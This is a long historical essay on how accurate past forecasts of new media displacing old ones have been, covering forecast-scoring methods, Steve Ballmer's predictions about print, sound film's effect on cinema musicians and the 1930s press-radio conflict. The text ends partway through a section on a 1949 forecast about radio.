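# How accurate past forecasts of technology displacing established media have been

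## What it means for one medium to displace another, and how a forecast is scored

Since the 1890s, people have forecast that a new medium would replace an old one. They expected the phonograph to replace the book, radio the newspaper, television the cinema, the e-reader the printed page, and streaming the television channel. A medium here is a way of making, carrying or presenting words, sound or pictures. The incumbent is the established medium that someone expects to be replaced, and displacement is its partial or complete loss of use, revenue or jobs to a newer technology. Some of these forecasts came true and some failed badly. Their overall accuracy is harder to state because it depends on what each forecaster meant and who grades the forecasts.

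The question matters now because people cite the record of past forecasters on both sides of the argument about artificial intelligence (AI). The economist Tyler Cowen responded to long-range AI forecasts by asking how good past thinkers had been at predicting the future. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, replied with a study in which the firm Arb Research graded hundreds of predictions from the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%, which Karnofsky thought was good enough that AI forecasts should not be dismissed. The programmer Dan Luu instead examined the futurists on a Wikipedia list and found that they all had poor records. According to the forum post *Dan Luu*, which summarises his essay, Luu counts this as evidence against today's long-range forecasting.

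Both writers covered technology in general rather than media, and they disagree partly about how to grade predictions. Admirers of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu reviewed the predictions behind that figure and got 7%.

### Four meanings of "X will kill Y"

The most drastic meaning is extinction, where nobody makes or sells Y any more. Loss of majority is a weaker claim, where Y survives but has less than half of the use or sales in its market. Absolute decline means that Y sells fewer copies or is used for fewer hours than before, whatever happens to the rest of the market. Job loss concerns the people who make Y, whose employment does not always rise and fall with Y's sales or use.

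Suppose someone forecasts in 2010 that computers will kill the printed crossword magazine by 2020. The magazines sell ten million copies a year at that point, and crossword apps sell none. In 2020 the magazines still sell ten million copies, but people also buy fifteen million puzzle collections for their phones, so print has 40% of the market. Publishers now use software to fill their grids and employ 50 compilers, down from 200. The forecast was right if "kill" means taking most of the market or eliminating most of the compilers' jobs, and wrong if it means ending the magazines or reducing their sales.

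So "print survived" is no answer to a forecast about printers, and "most people switched" is no defence of a forecast that everyone would.

### Scoring a forecast

A score needs the forecaster's name and the date of the forecast, the exact wording, the threshold, the date by which the event should happen, the outcome, the slip and a grade. The threshold is the level at which the forecast counts as fulfilled, such as "more than half of sales". The slip is the number of years between the forecast date and the date the event happened, or the years overdue so far. There are four grades:

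- **Met by its date.** The medium crossed the threshold on time or early.
- **Right direction but late.** It crossed the threshold after the date.
- **Wrong direction or extent.** The date has passed and the medium has not crossed the threshold, or has moved the other way. A forecast that a medium would hold its ground fails here too if the medium did not.
- **Not yet due.**

A forecast counts as "late" only if the event has since happened. Otherwise, any failed forecast could be called late instead of wrong. BetaNews' *Looking back at my 2018 predictions, I was somehow 70 percent correct* reviews a prediction that 5G would replace older kinds of broadband. It acknowledges that this had not happened but says it was "only a matter of time". That may be right, but an overdue forecast counts as "wrong extent", with the years overdue recorded beside it, until the event happens.

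Earlier studies scored forecasts differently. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, had ten senior army scientists grade 81 statements from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020 on a scale from 0 to 1, with partial credit for forecasts that were half or mostly true. Partial credit is fair to the forecaster, but readers can't tell from a grade of 0.5 whether the date or the substance was wrong. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reported that a panel found fewer than half of 100 forecasts from 1967 "good and timely", which also combines substance and date. Kott and Perconti describe a study by Fye and colleagues that, for dates alone, allowed a margin of 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side, or three years for a ten-year forecast. Recording the error in the date separately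 lets readers apply their own margin.

Kott and Perconti also counted a technology as having arrived once a working system had passed its tests, gone on sale or entered use, even experimentally, anywhere in the developed world. That standard makes sense for weapons, which armies may have no occasion to use. It would be far too generous for displacement, because the forecast is about what people do with the new device, and producing the device is usually the easy part.

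Many forecasts are too vague to score this way. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, contrasts a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which has no standard for "reliable". Muehlhauser asks whether every reasonable interpretation gives the same verdict. If so, the forecast gets one grade. Otherwise, each interpretation needs its own. A forecast without a date can still be graded on direction and extent, but it cannot be scored for slip.

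Hedged forecasts are even harder to score. *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious* (Tetlock, 2016) reports that "it might happen" can mean any probability from 9% to 64%, and "a real possibility" anything from 22% to 89%. Kott and Perconti removed such wording, so that "it is possible that X" became "X will be available by 2020". The result can be scored, but the forecaster never said it, so a forecast that says only that something "might" happen is better left unscored.

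Even the score of a firmly worded forecast can be disputed. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this as incorrect, and the first objection from Karnofsky's readers was to that grade. The grade depends on whether "space travel" means putting anyone in orbit, which happened within twelve years, or carrying ordinary passengers, which did not.

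### Ballmer's forecasts, 2007 to 2009

Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, forecast three times that within ten years all media would reach people over the internet and none on paper. His forecasts make a good test because they have a date and a threshold, a record of his words survives, and he qualified them in ways that change their meaning.

He made the first on 12 October 2007, at a conference of American advertisers in Phoenix. In *Steve Ballmer*, the transcript that Microsoft published, Ballmer (2007) predicted that everything people thought of as media, including print and television, would arrive digitally over internet technology within ten years. He credited the idea to the company's top technical staff, who went away once a year to work out what technology would change over the next five to ten years. Of print he said, "everything you read, you will read on a screen."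 He reasoned that screens would become as light and thin as paper, and that people would then stop using paper. He told the audience he would settle for 12 years instead of ten, and he granted that their parents might "never get there". That exception does not fit well with "everything", because those parents would still be reading on paper.

Steve Ballmer of Microsoft gave the best-known version in a June 2008 interview with the Washington Post (Whoriskey 2008, *Microsoft’s Steve Ballmer unplugged*). He expected "no media consumption left" in ten years "that is not delivered over an IP network" (IP is the Internet Protocol, the rules by which data travels online), and said, "There will be no newspapers, no magazines that are delivered in paper form." When the interviewer questioned the ten years, Ballmer replied, "If it’s 14 or if it’s eight, it’s immaterial to my fundamental point." This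 moves the latest date to 2022, a year later than Fye and colleagues' margin would allow, but he was still predicting that paper newspapers and magazines would disappear entirely.

The wording of the third forecast, from the Cannes advertising festival in June 2009, is in doubt. According to The Media Leader's *Microsoft CEO*, Ballmer told the audience, "There won’t be newspapers, magazines and TV programs." Seattle Weekly reproduced the Guardian's text, in which an editor had inserted "only traditional" in square brackets before "newspapers". The insertion changes the forecast from newspapers ceasing to exist to newspapers also being online.

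Microsoft's own transcript, *Ballmer Honored at Cannes Lions International Advertising Festival 2009* (2009), does not settle the matter because the disputed sentence is missing. The text resumes mid-thought with "maybe offline and separate", the words that end the sentence after the disputed one in the press versions. The transcript does include Ballmer's remark that he was speaking partly as a seller of advertising, a business worth more than $2 billion to Microsoft.

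Ballmer's emailed answer to Patricia Sellers of Fortune magazine is better evidence. She interviewed him on stage that day but ran out of time to ask whether he really meant that nobody would print magazines and newspapers in 2019. He wrote afterwards, "I really really think print goes away" (Sellers, 2009, in *Power Point*). The literal reading is therefore right, at least for print.

The three forecasts fell due between October 2017 and June 2019. A year before the first fell due, Fortune (2016) quoted the media critic Jack Shafer on the print editions "where the vast majority of their readers still reside". American network and cable television had passed its peak by the end of 2018, according to BetaNews, and was losing subscribers, but it was still running. A single surviving magazine disproves the forecast of "no magazines", and Fortune survives. In June 2026 the web page with Sellers's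 article still had links for buying single issues and for "International Print".

| Reading | Due | Outcome by December 2026 | Slip | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal, 2007: all reading on screens, all media over the internet | October 2017 | Paper and broadcasting survive | 9 years overdue | Wrong extent |
| Literal, 2008: no newspapers or magazines on paper | June 2018 | Both survive on paper | 8 years overdue | Wrong extent |
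| The 2008 forecast with 14 years allowed | June 2022 | Both survive on paper | 4 years overdue | Wrong extent |
| Literal, 2009: print "goes away" | June 2019 | Print survives | 7 years overdue | Wrong extent |
| Softened, 2009: no "only traditional" newspapers or magazines | June 2019 | Nearly all publish online too | None | Met by its date |

The softened reading counts as correct because it predicts so little. Shafer wrote in 2016 that publishers had made their "mad dash" onto the web two decades earlier, so a newspaper that existed only on paper was already unusual when Ballmer spoke at Cannes. Weakening "all" to "most" also makes the forecast easy to meet. In another Microsoft transcript, headed *Steve Ballmer*, he gave the weekly hours that Americans spent on each medium: 32 on the internet, 19 on television, 7 on radio and music, and 8 on books, newspapers, magazines and direct marketing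 together. The internet already had 48% of those 66 hours, so a forecast that it would pass half would almost certainly have come true, but would have been of little use to advertisers.

Ballmer was right about the direction of change but wrong that the displacement would be total, which was the interesting part of his forecast. He made an overprediction, a forecast of more or faster displacement than occurred, and it would still be wrong if its deadline were extended by any reasonable amount.

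### Which forecasts people remember

Ballmer is more famous for another forecast from 2007, that there was "no chance" of the iPhone getting "any significant market share". Collections such as *Bad Tech Predictions* usually quote only that sentence, but Fortune (2008) printed the rest. Ballmer went on to say that he would rather have Microsoft's software in 60%, 70% or 80% of the 1.3 billion phones sold than in the "2% or 3%" that Apple might get. Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy*, a summary of a book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, uses the case to show how much a forecast's assessed accuracy depends on the standard used to judge it. The iPhone took 42% of American smartphones but, as Shortform also notes, only 6% of all phones worldwide. Ballmer was referring to all phones, so his figure was too low by a factor of two or three. This was an underprediction, a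 forecast of less displacement than occurred, but the error was much smaller than the short quotation suggests.

Dull forecasts rarely get into collections, even when they are correct. Two forecasts about newspapers, neither of them famous, are examples. A newspaper employee replying to Ballmer on Social Media Today in 2008 expected that papers would not vanish in 10, 14 or 20 years, but that far fewer people would read them. The first two of those dates have passed, and the forecast has held. The communications consultant Shel Holtz set a very clear threshold when he bet $100 that people would still be able to buy a newspaper from a street-corner rack in ten years. Holtz was right about the racks, but wrong in guessing that the papers in them would turn to very local news.

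This is selection bias, because the forecasts people repeat are not a representative sample of the forecasts people made. It can make forecasters look better or worse than they are. Luu found that futurists with poor records tend to cite their few correct predictions to promote new ones, and Muehlhauser observes that most arguments for or against long-range forecasting rely on a few selected anecdotes. A base rate, the share of past cases in which the event happened, would be near zero if calculated from a list of blunders and near one if calculated from a futurist's publicity. Either figure would invalidate a reference-class forecast, which starts from the outcomes of similar past cases, and neither could show the overall direction of forecasters' errors.

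Some well-known forecasts are also misattributed, either because someone else made them or because nobody did. For example, admirers of the designer Buckminster Fuller credit him with predicting Bitcoin. Luu went back to the interview and found Fuller describing a future energy-based system of accounting for wealth, which bears little resemblance to a digital currency.

More often, the forecast is credited to the right person but its wording has changed. MediaPost's *Ballmer* put a firm "By 2018" in its headline and left out the remark about eight or 14 years. TV Technology's *Microsoft's Ballmer predicts all traditional media will disappear in 10 years* reported the Phoenix speech, in which Ballmer discussed how television would be delivered and cited AT&T and British Telecom projects to send it over the internet. A channel delivered that way at its scheduled time has not disappeared, so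 grading the headline would score Ballmer on a forecast about television that he did not make in Phoenix.

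## Recorded music and the musicians it replaced

Like Ballmer, the American bandleader John Philip Sousa had money at stake in the technology he made forecasts about. He composed popular marches such as "The Stars and Stripes Forever", and by 1906 manufacturers were selling music like his on phonograph records and on the perforated paper rolls that worked player pianos. In a magazine essay that year, he forecast that these machines would end amateur music-making in the United States, but it survived. Two decades later, recorded music displaced large numbers of professional musicians who played in cinemas, though Sousa had expected professionals to remain.

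### Sousa's forecast of 1906

In *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, Sousa (1906) argued that families bought pianos and banjos, paid teachers and made their children practise because they had no easier way of getting music at home. Once a machine could supply it "without the labor of study", he expected children to stop practising and thought it "simply a question of time when the amateur disappears entirely". Music teachers would lose their living and the country band would vanish, leaving "only the mechanical device and the professional executant". He took falling sales of the cheaper instruments as a sign that this had already begun. Parts of the essay are comedy and shouldn't be scored as forecasts, such as the regiment that marches to war behind a huge phonograph on a 100-horsepower car.

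Sousa called himself "an alarmist, admittedly swayed in part by personal interest". Composers earned nothing from records or piano rolls, and a federal appeals court had just ruled that a piano roll was not a copy of the sheet music. Congress was considering a bill to give composers control over mechanical reproduction, and Sousa said this dispute was his immediate reason for writing the essay. Warfield (2009), in *John Philip Sousa and ‘The Menace of Mechanical Music’*, places the essay in a larger scheme to win public support for the copyright revision of 1909. Modern writers have often called Sousa a hypocrite because his own band made many recordings, but he was not contradicting himself if his main complaint was that composers went unpaid. His personal interest doesn't make his forecast wrong, but it may explain why he wrote "disappears entirely" when a decline would have been much easier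 to defend.

Sousa gave no date, so the timing of his forecast cannot be checked. He was wrong about the extent of the decline, because people still play music for pleasure. Union records show that country bands also still existed a generation later. In 1930 the American Federation of Musicians had about 140,000 members in the United States and Canada, and according to International Musician's *President's Report to Boston Convention* (1930), slightly more than half were not professionals. Hundreds of bands, particularly in smaller towns, were made up of these nonprofessionals. When the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) studied Washington, D.C., it found that 305 of the local union's 748 members had other occupations, including 64 government employees, 48 clerks and 17 mechanics and machinists.

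However, these part-timers played for money, so their numbers are weak evidence of how many people played the piano at home, where Sousa's argument is most plausible. Testing the weaker claim that fewer people would play at home requires figures for instrument sales and pupils, not union membership. People were still making his forecast in 1930. In the issue of International Musician that published the membership figures, Katherine Morgan asked whether America was becoming a nation that consumed music rather than produced it.

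### How sound film emptied the orchestra pit

For two decades after Sousa's essay, silent film created work for professional musicians, who had feared at first that cinemas would show films without music. The films turned out to need accompaniment, and Joseph Weber, the union's president, credited them in his 1930 report with increasing the number of theatre musicians at least tenfold. In *President Weber's Annual Report*, Weber (1931) estimated that a third of the union's 60,000 professionals worked in theatres by the beginning of 1928, compared with barely a tenth before the film industry developed. He wrote in the 1930 report that no one had dreamt of anything upsetting this arrangement, and that sound film came as "a thunderbolt out of a clear sky".

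Warner Bros. released *Don Juan* in August 1926 with a score recorded on the Vitaphone system, and Fox demonstrated its rival system, Movietone, the next year. Cinemas adopted sound slowly at first, then very fast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931), in the August issue of its *Monthly Labor Review*, counted 140 sound projectors nationwide in August 1927. By January 1929, 1,300 theatres had the equipment, and two years later 13,128 of 21,993 did, or 60%.

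The recorded score in sound films, not the dialogue that made them famous, put cinema musicians out of work. It replaced the music that a pianist, organist or small orchestra had played during the film. Ordinary cinemas, by far the most numerous kind, had employed between one and seven musicians and now needed none. Theatres that mixed films with vaudeville (live variety acts) still needed an orchestra, as did the grandest houses, such as the Roxy in New York, which had 50 to 75 players and also gave concerts.

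Owners of larger cinemas had a strong financial reason to replace musicians with recorded sound. According to TIME's *Musicians' Plight* (1929), fifteen players at the average wage of $60 a week cost $46,800 a year, while sound equipment for a theatre with 2,500 seats or more cost at most $15,500. Before running costs, the equipment paid for itself within about 17 weeks.

Contracts delayed some of the dismissals. Allegro's *Musicians vs. the Talkies* (2010), paraphrasing the historian Robin Kelley, describes a 1927 strike in St. Louis that won cinema musicians seven weeks on full pay without playing. At the Strand in Akron, Ohio, musicians performed for 15 minutes on weekdays but had to sit in the pit for three hours, because leaving would have broken their contract. Other employers dismissed musicians sooner. Variety (November 1928) reported that the Loew's chain had dropped about 125 in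 and around New York and at least 100 elsewhere.

Washington's first cinema installed sound in December 1927 and its last had done so by the middle of 1930, but the musicians lost their jobs all at once in October 1930, when the union and the theatre owners signed a new agreement. Someone checking the employment figures that summer could have concluded that sound film was harmless to musicians.

### Counting the lost jobs

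The best national figures come from the union treasurer's records of which working members had paid 2% of their income into a defence fund. The Bureau used these records to count 19,780 theatre musicians in 1928–29, 13,860 in 1929–30 and 9,795 in 1930–31. It printed the two-year loss as 9,885, a number that later histories repeat, but the difference between its yearly figures is 9,985. Either way, about half the jobs had gone. Records from the New York local show a similar fall, from 3,200 theatre musicians in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931.

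The Bureau treated these counts as figures for the United States, although the union also covered Canada. The union's 1930 report gives 19,780 as the result of an earlier survey and 19,250 as the number once the tax was in force, a difference that hardly changes the proportion. A bigger problem is that cinemas had begun dismissing musicians before the count started. Kelley's figure for 1926 is around 22,000. If it is comparable with the tax records, the loss over five years was about 12,000 jobs, or 55%.

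TIME wrote in May 1929, without giving a source, that sound films had already put an estimated 35,000 musicians out of work. That cannot be right if it refers to theatre jobs, because there had never been that many, and most of the musicians who held them were still working. TIME also reported that about 2,000 theatres had sound equipment, which would mean 17 or 18 dismissals at each, but an ordinary cinema had employed seven musicians at most. Later that year, TIME reported that Weber put the number at 10,000. Even that was probably too high for 1929, since the tax records show a loss of this size only in 1931.

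### Separating sound from the Depression

Wall Street crashed in October 1929, in the middle of the period the tax records cover, so some of these musicians might have lost their jobs anyway. For this reason, the Bureau chose Washington for its November 1931 study. It believed the slump had affected Washington less than any other city of its size, and every cinema there had converted to sound.

Washington's cinemas cut their permanent musicians from 193 to 72, a loss of 63%. The city's theatres were segregated, and at the three grand houses for white audiences, which still put on live acts, the number fell from 78 to 61. The other white cinemas went from 92 musicians to 9, and the Black cinemas from 23 to 2. This pattern is better evidence than the total that recorded sound replaced musicians. A general slump would have hurt all the cinemas, but the losses were heaviest where a recorded score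 could replace everything the musicians did.

The Depression still accounts for part of the national loss. By 1931 managers were cutting vaudeville to save money, and they cut musicians and stage crews along with the acts. It is hard to say how much of the second year's loss this explains. In Britain, the Minister of Labour, Margaret Bondfield, told Parliament that 4,478 people had registered as unemployed musicians, and that there was no information to show how far talking films were responsible (Hansard, 1931).

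Falling demand for films cannot explain why the dismissals began. By Kelley's figures, weekly attendance at American cinemas rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930. Attendance figures from this period are rough (Weber's report gives 16 million), but the film companies also thought business was excellent. In July 1929 Fox's general manager said that cinemas were doing 30% more business than in 1928, according to *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of early sound film. In the early 1930s, however, every studio reorganised or retrenched, according to *Boom to Bust*, another film history, and several went into receivership. The historian James Lorence notes that the industry still recovered much faster than most.

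Cinema prospered with recorded sound, so a forecast that the technology would damage it would have been wrong. A forecast that half of cinema's musicians would lose their jobs to recorded sound would have come true within five years. People who cite this case in arguments about AI need to specify whether they mean the medium or the people who work in it.

### Forecasts of recovery

Weber assured his members that the hardship was temporary. *The Birth of the Talkies* quotes him as saying that within a year or so the industry would "adjust itself back to the ...". In April 1929 the New York Times told musicians that the crisis was already over. Its editorial said that Hollywood had spent more than $20 million on sound studios, and that each studio now kept two or more orchestras where the silent studios had used two to four musicians. The Times was right that studios were hiring, but it did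 not compare the number of studios with the number of cinemas. A month later TIME estimated that the main producers' studios together needed 150 to 175 players a week.

The Bureau quotes an earlier reassurance from the theatre producer David Belasco, who wrote in 1919 that films did not "threaten to cross the path of real drama". The number of theatres that could host touring plays fell from 1,500 in 1917 to fewer than 500 in 1927, before sound films had any effect.

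The union tried to make Weber's forecast come true. He thought strikes and boycotts would fail because the public does not give up a machine out of sympathy for the people it replaces. The union would instead persuade audiences that recorded music was worse than live music. In autumn 1929 it placed an advertisement in some 600 newspapers, showing a robot plucking a harp while a muse wept and a dog howled. The budget was up to $500,000, or about $9 million in 2025 money, according to Bunk's *When Hollywood Union Members Embraced Artificial Music*. Readers could join a Music Defense League, and Weber claimed millions of sympathisers.

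In June 1931, with half the theatre jobs gone, Weber told the union's convention that the campaign had worked. He said the public was tiring of recorded music and the theatres would "without any doubt" employ more musicians. His main evidence was that cinemas had become less popular. The Depression is a simpler explanation, and Weber had opened the same report with a long account of it. His claim that the campaign protected the pay of musicians who still had work was stronger. Between 1928–29 and 1929–30, the number of theatre musicians fell by 28% and their total wages by 29%, so average pay barely changed. However, the union's contracts could have kept pay steady without the advertising.

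By the summer of 1936 the campaign had clearly failed to win over audiences, and the union's New York local turned to mass meetings, pickets and a boycott of cinemas without musicians. It printed 50,000 buttons and later concentrated on the RKO chain, which ran 28 cinemas in the city. The national union refused to support the local, which called off the strike on 8 July 1937 without getting the orchestras back.

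Other forecasts overstated the losses. In September 1928 a press cable from London, preserved in Papers Past's *Tinned Music*, predicted that 50,000 American musicians would "shortly" be out of work, more than twice the number who worked in theatres. Sousa and Weber both had interests to defend. Sousa overstated the threat, probably to alarm Congress, and Weber understated it, probably to calm his members.

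Walter Damrosch, a well-known conductor who worked for the broadcaster NBC, made the best forecast about live music, though the union treated him as a traitor. He urged musicians to stop fighting recorded sound. He believed it would spread an interest in fine music and that many smaller cities would form symphony orchestras, which would relieve unemployment. Weber replied that orchestras depended on rich donors. In 1929, TIME had also thought new orchestras unlikely, because each needed a subsidy of $100,000 to $200,000 a year. But International Musician (1940), the journal that had printed Weber's reply, reported that eighteen new orchestras were founded in 1932 alone. Even if each had 100 players, like the major orchestras, they would have employed only 1,800 people.

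| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Slip | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sousa, 1906: amateurs disappear entirely | No date | Amateurs still play | Not scored | Wrong extent |
| Belasco, 1919: films no threat to drama | No date | Two-thirds of touring venues gone by 1927 | Not scored | Wrong direction |
| Press cable, 1928: 50,000 American musicians out of work | "Shortly" | About 10,000 theatre jobs lost by 1931 | Not scored | Wrong extent |
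| Weber, about 1929: return to "the human element" | About 1930 | Theatre jobs halved by 1931 and orchestras not restored | About 96 years overdue | Wrong direction |
| New York Times, 1929: crisis over | April 1929 | Most of the losses came afterwards | Not scored | Wrong direction |
| TIME, 1929: new symphony orchestras unlikely | No date | Eighteen founded in 1932 | Not scored | Wrong direction |
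| Damrosch, by 1931: new orchestras in smaller cities | No date | Eighteen founded in 1932, though not all necessarily in smaller cities | Not scored | Right direction |

### Who gained, and what became of the musicians

Projectionists did best. A silent projector had needed one man and a boy to help him, while a sound projector needed two licensed men in most unionised theatres. Membership of the union for projectionists and stagehands rose from 24,342 in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, and its president attributed the whole increase to projectionists. The five big cinema chains claimed that theatres had hired more new operators than the 10,000 or so musicians they had lost, but the union grew by fewer than 7,700 members, which does not support the claim. Figures from Washington do not support it either. Theatres there went from 69 operators and 34 assistants to 107 operators, a gain of only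 four jobs. The 34 assistants were promoted, and their pay rose from about $15 a week to at least $40.

Songwriters had a short boom. Every studio was making musicals, and at the end of 1929 George and Ira Gershwin signed a $100,000 contract with Fox. By June 1931, according to Weber, the songwriters had left Hollywood and gone home. The players who recorded film scores earned $350 to $600 a week, several times a theatre wage, but few of the unemployed musicians were good enough for the work. Radio employed another 500 to 600 musicians nationwide. Together, studios and radio offered fewer than 800 jobs, some of which existed before sound film, while nearly 10,000 jobs were lost.

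The Bureau traced what had happened to 101 white musicians whom Washington's cinemas had dismissed, about a year after they lost their jobs:

| Situation in 1931 | Musicians |
|---|---|
| Full-time work in music | 11 |
| Part-time work in music | 19 |
| Work outside music | 21 |
| No work, supported by family | 13 |
| No work and no support | 9 |
| Left Washington | 20 |
| Unknown | 8 |

A few of the dismissed musicians were better off. One had been studying law while he played, started work as a lawyer a week after his dismissal, and preferred his new prospects to his old wage. An organist who had earned $62 a week was more typical. He became chief usher in the same theatre for $10, plus $15 for handling its advertising. Another man, who had once played with the singer Chaliapin at the Petrograd opera, had put $5,000 into a music shop and was living off the capital. Broadcasting was the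 one growing source of work, but in April 1931 a Washington station paid its 81 musicians an average of $63 for four weeks, less than most of the city's theatre musicians had earned in one week.

The union eventually got money from recorded music, but not jobs. James Petrillo, who replaced Weber in 1940, called strikes against the record companies in 1942–44 and 1948. Brooks (1997), in *Stage to Studio*, a review of James Kraft's history of the subject, thinks Petrillo could never have stopped recording but credits him with forcing employers to pay into royalty funds for displaced musicians. Sousa had wanted similar payments for composers in 1906.

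## Radio against newspapers, and television against radio and cinema

Cinema musicians were employees, and the owners who dismissed them profited from recorded sound. Newspaper publishers faced radio in the same years, but they owned the older medium and could defend it. They also controlled most of the news that radio stations wanted to broadcast, and for a time they refused to supply it. They lost that fight, but their newspapers survived. Television later took over most of what network radio had offered and most of the cinema's audience, but film studios remained and the number of radio stations grew.

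### Early forecasts about radio and the newspaper

In March 1922 the American magazine Radio News described a banker flying between London and New York on the "Twenty-first Century Flyer". He puts a small rubber disk over his ear to hear the financial news, because broadcasting "had long displaced the daily newspaper". Gizmodo's *1922* reprints the passage and the magazine's evidence. Hungary had had a spoken "telephone newspaper", sent over wires, for more than 25 years. About 200 banks and brokers in Holland were getting prices from the Amsterdam exchange by radio, and the German government had set up a station near Berlin for general news.

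All this showed that people could send news by wire or radio, but not that anyone would stop buying newspapers. The Hungarian telephone service suggests people would keep buying them, since it had run alongside printed papers for a quarter of a century. If the aircraft's name gives the date, the forecast was due by 2001 at the latest. Its grade is "wrong extent", and it is at least 25 years overdue.

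The journalist Bruce Bliven went further the same year. The blog post *Looking backward at the future* quotes his prediction, from the New York Times, that "trained orators will dictate the news of the world day and night" instead of newspapers. He also predicted that a single orchestra would play to the whole planet and that all universities would merge into one that taught by radio. Taken literally, all of these predictions were wrong, but he gave no date and may have been partly joking, as Sousa was with his phonograph on wheels.

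Silas Bent, a tabloid reporter turned media critic, made a more careful forecast in Century magazine in January 1929, which Gizmodo Australia quotes at length. Bent expected newspapers to survive by giving up whatever radio did better. By his account, radio had already practically ended the "extra", the special edition that newsboys sold when a big story broke. Publishers hardly missed it, because three-quarters of their revenue came from advertising and extras brought in no more advertising. He thought there would be fewer main newspapers, and that they would leave sport and spectacle to radio and concentrate on explaining events, while a separate sensational press entertained everyone else. He also thought a machine in the dining room might one day print the morning paper from radio signals.

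Television worried him more, although it was still experimental. He asked who would want to read about a president's message to Congress after watching and hearing the president deliver it in colour. Another Century writer had said more bluntly the year before that even the picture tabloid would be "doomed" once radio and television combined.

Bent was right that newspapers would survive radio. He was wrong about home printing, which companies tried without success in the 1930s and 1940s, and Gizmodo Australia doubts that serious and sensational journalism ever really separated. He phrased his fear of television as a question, so it cannot be scored, but he was probably right to rank television as a greater threat than radio. The same article attributes the end of evening newspapers, about half a century later, to television's evening news, whereas radio had ended only the extra. In 1951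 John S. Hayes, who ran the Washington Post's radio station, also warned newspaper editors that the public would "drift" to radio and television unless newspapers worked out what they could do better, according to Nieman Reports. The much larger decline of printed newspapers came later, with the internet.

### The press-radio conflict

Newspapers helped radio grow in the early 1920s. They published circuit diagrams, answered readers' technical questions and reported on the previous night's reception. Some bought stations to advertise themselves, as the Chicago Tribune did with WGN, named for the "World's Greatest Newspaper". *Media at War* (Jackaway, 1995) estimates that newspapers owned or had ties to between 50 and 100 of the roughly 500 stations then on the air. Since there were almost 1,900 newspapers, most publishers had no share in radio.

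The wire services, which supplied newspapers with reports from elsewhere, also had conflicting interests. The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative whose members contributed their own news, so a big-city member's radio station could broadcast a small-town paper's story before that paper went on sale. The United Press (UP) and the International News Service (INS) gathered their own news and sold it, so they saw radio as a way to compete with AP. When AP refused to let its members broadcast the 1924 election results, many of them got the results from UP.

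Most historians have explained the conflict as a fight over advertising, but Jackaway thinks publishers also feared losing their position. Radio raised the question of who counted as a journalist. It let wire-service news reach the public without going through a newspaper, and let politicians speak to voters directly. In public, publishers warned that radio news endangered objectivity, property rights and democracy. Jackaway says it is impossible to know whether they believed this, but they evidently thought it was their best argument.

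The Depression led publishers to act on these worries. According to Jackaway, annual newspaper advertising fell from about $800 million before the crash to $450 million in 1933, while radio advertising doubled from $40 million in 1929 to $80 million in 1932. Even if radio's entire $40 million gain had come out of newspapers, it would account for only about a ninth of their $350 million loss, but publishers could easily see a connection.

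Radio had also begun to beat newspapers to big stories. After the kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's baby son in March 1932, stations broadcast hundreds of bulletins within a week, and publishers complained that the bulletins were hurting sales. Early the next year, a gunman shot at President-elect Franklin Roosevelt in Miami. The newspaper reporters travelling with Roosevelt were waiting at the railway station, because he had told them he would say nothing of interest that evening. But a local radio station was covering his appearance live, and CBS had the news on its national network within minutes.

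In April 1933 AP's members voted to stop supplying the networks with news, and UP and INS soon did the same. The publishers' association also urged newspapers to print radio listings only as paid advertising. CBS responded by opening news bureaus in five cities. At NBC, Abe Schechter gathered most of the news himself by telephone. He found that almost anyone would take a call from NBC, even while newspaper reporters waited outside.

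The networks nevertheless asked for peace after a few months. On 11 and 12 December 1933, at the Hotel Biltmore in New York, the presidents of CBS and NBC accepted terms that heavily favoured the publishers:

- CBS would close its news service, and NBC would not develop one.
- A new Press-Radio Bureau would turn wire reports into two daily bulletins of at most five minutes each, and the broadcasters would pay for it.
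- Stations could not read the morning bulletin before 9:30 a.m. or the evening one before 9 p.m., by which time the newspapers were already on sale.
- Stations could not sell sponsorship for the bulletins.
- Radio commentators could not discuss news less than twelve hours old.

Nobody signed the Biltmore agreement, because the publishers' lawyer feared that it might count as an illegal restraint of trade. It covered only the networks and their affiliates, about 150 of the country's 600 stations, and the rest still wanted news. Herbert Moore, who had been CBS's news editor until the agreement closed its news service, hired many of his former colleagues and founded the Transradio Press Service. Within nine months he claimed more than 150 client stations. UP and INS did not want to leave this market to Moore, so in 1935 they began selling news for sponsored broadcasts. The Press-Radio Bureau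 closed in December 1938, and AP lifted its ban on sponsored news the following spring.

By then many publishers had dropped their opposition to radio and become involved in it themselves. Between 1934 and 1938, the number of stations that newspapers owned or had ties to rose from 100 (about 15% of all stations) to 211 (nearly 30%). J. R. Knowland, publisher of the Oakland Tribune, had already said in 1929 that publishers could not "sweep back the ocean with a broom" and that radio was here to stay.

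Jackaway calls this a war that the newspapers lost. That is true if their aim was to stop radio from broadcasting news, but it does not support the Radio News forecast. Publishers lost their monopoly on daily news but kept their newspapers, and a growing number made money from both newspapers and radio.

### Aylesworth's forecast of 1949

Merlin Aylesworth, NBC's first president, had represented the network at the Biltmore. By 1949 he worked in advertising and thought radio was finished. Look magazine was due to publish his article "Radio Is Doomed" in its 26 April issue, and sent an early copy to Wayne Coy, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American stations. Coy discussed the article in a speech to the National Association of Broadcasters on 11 April.

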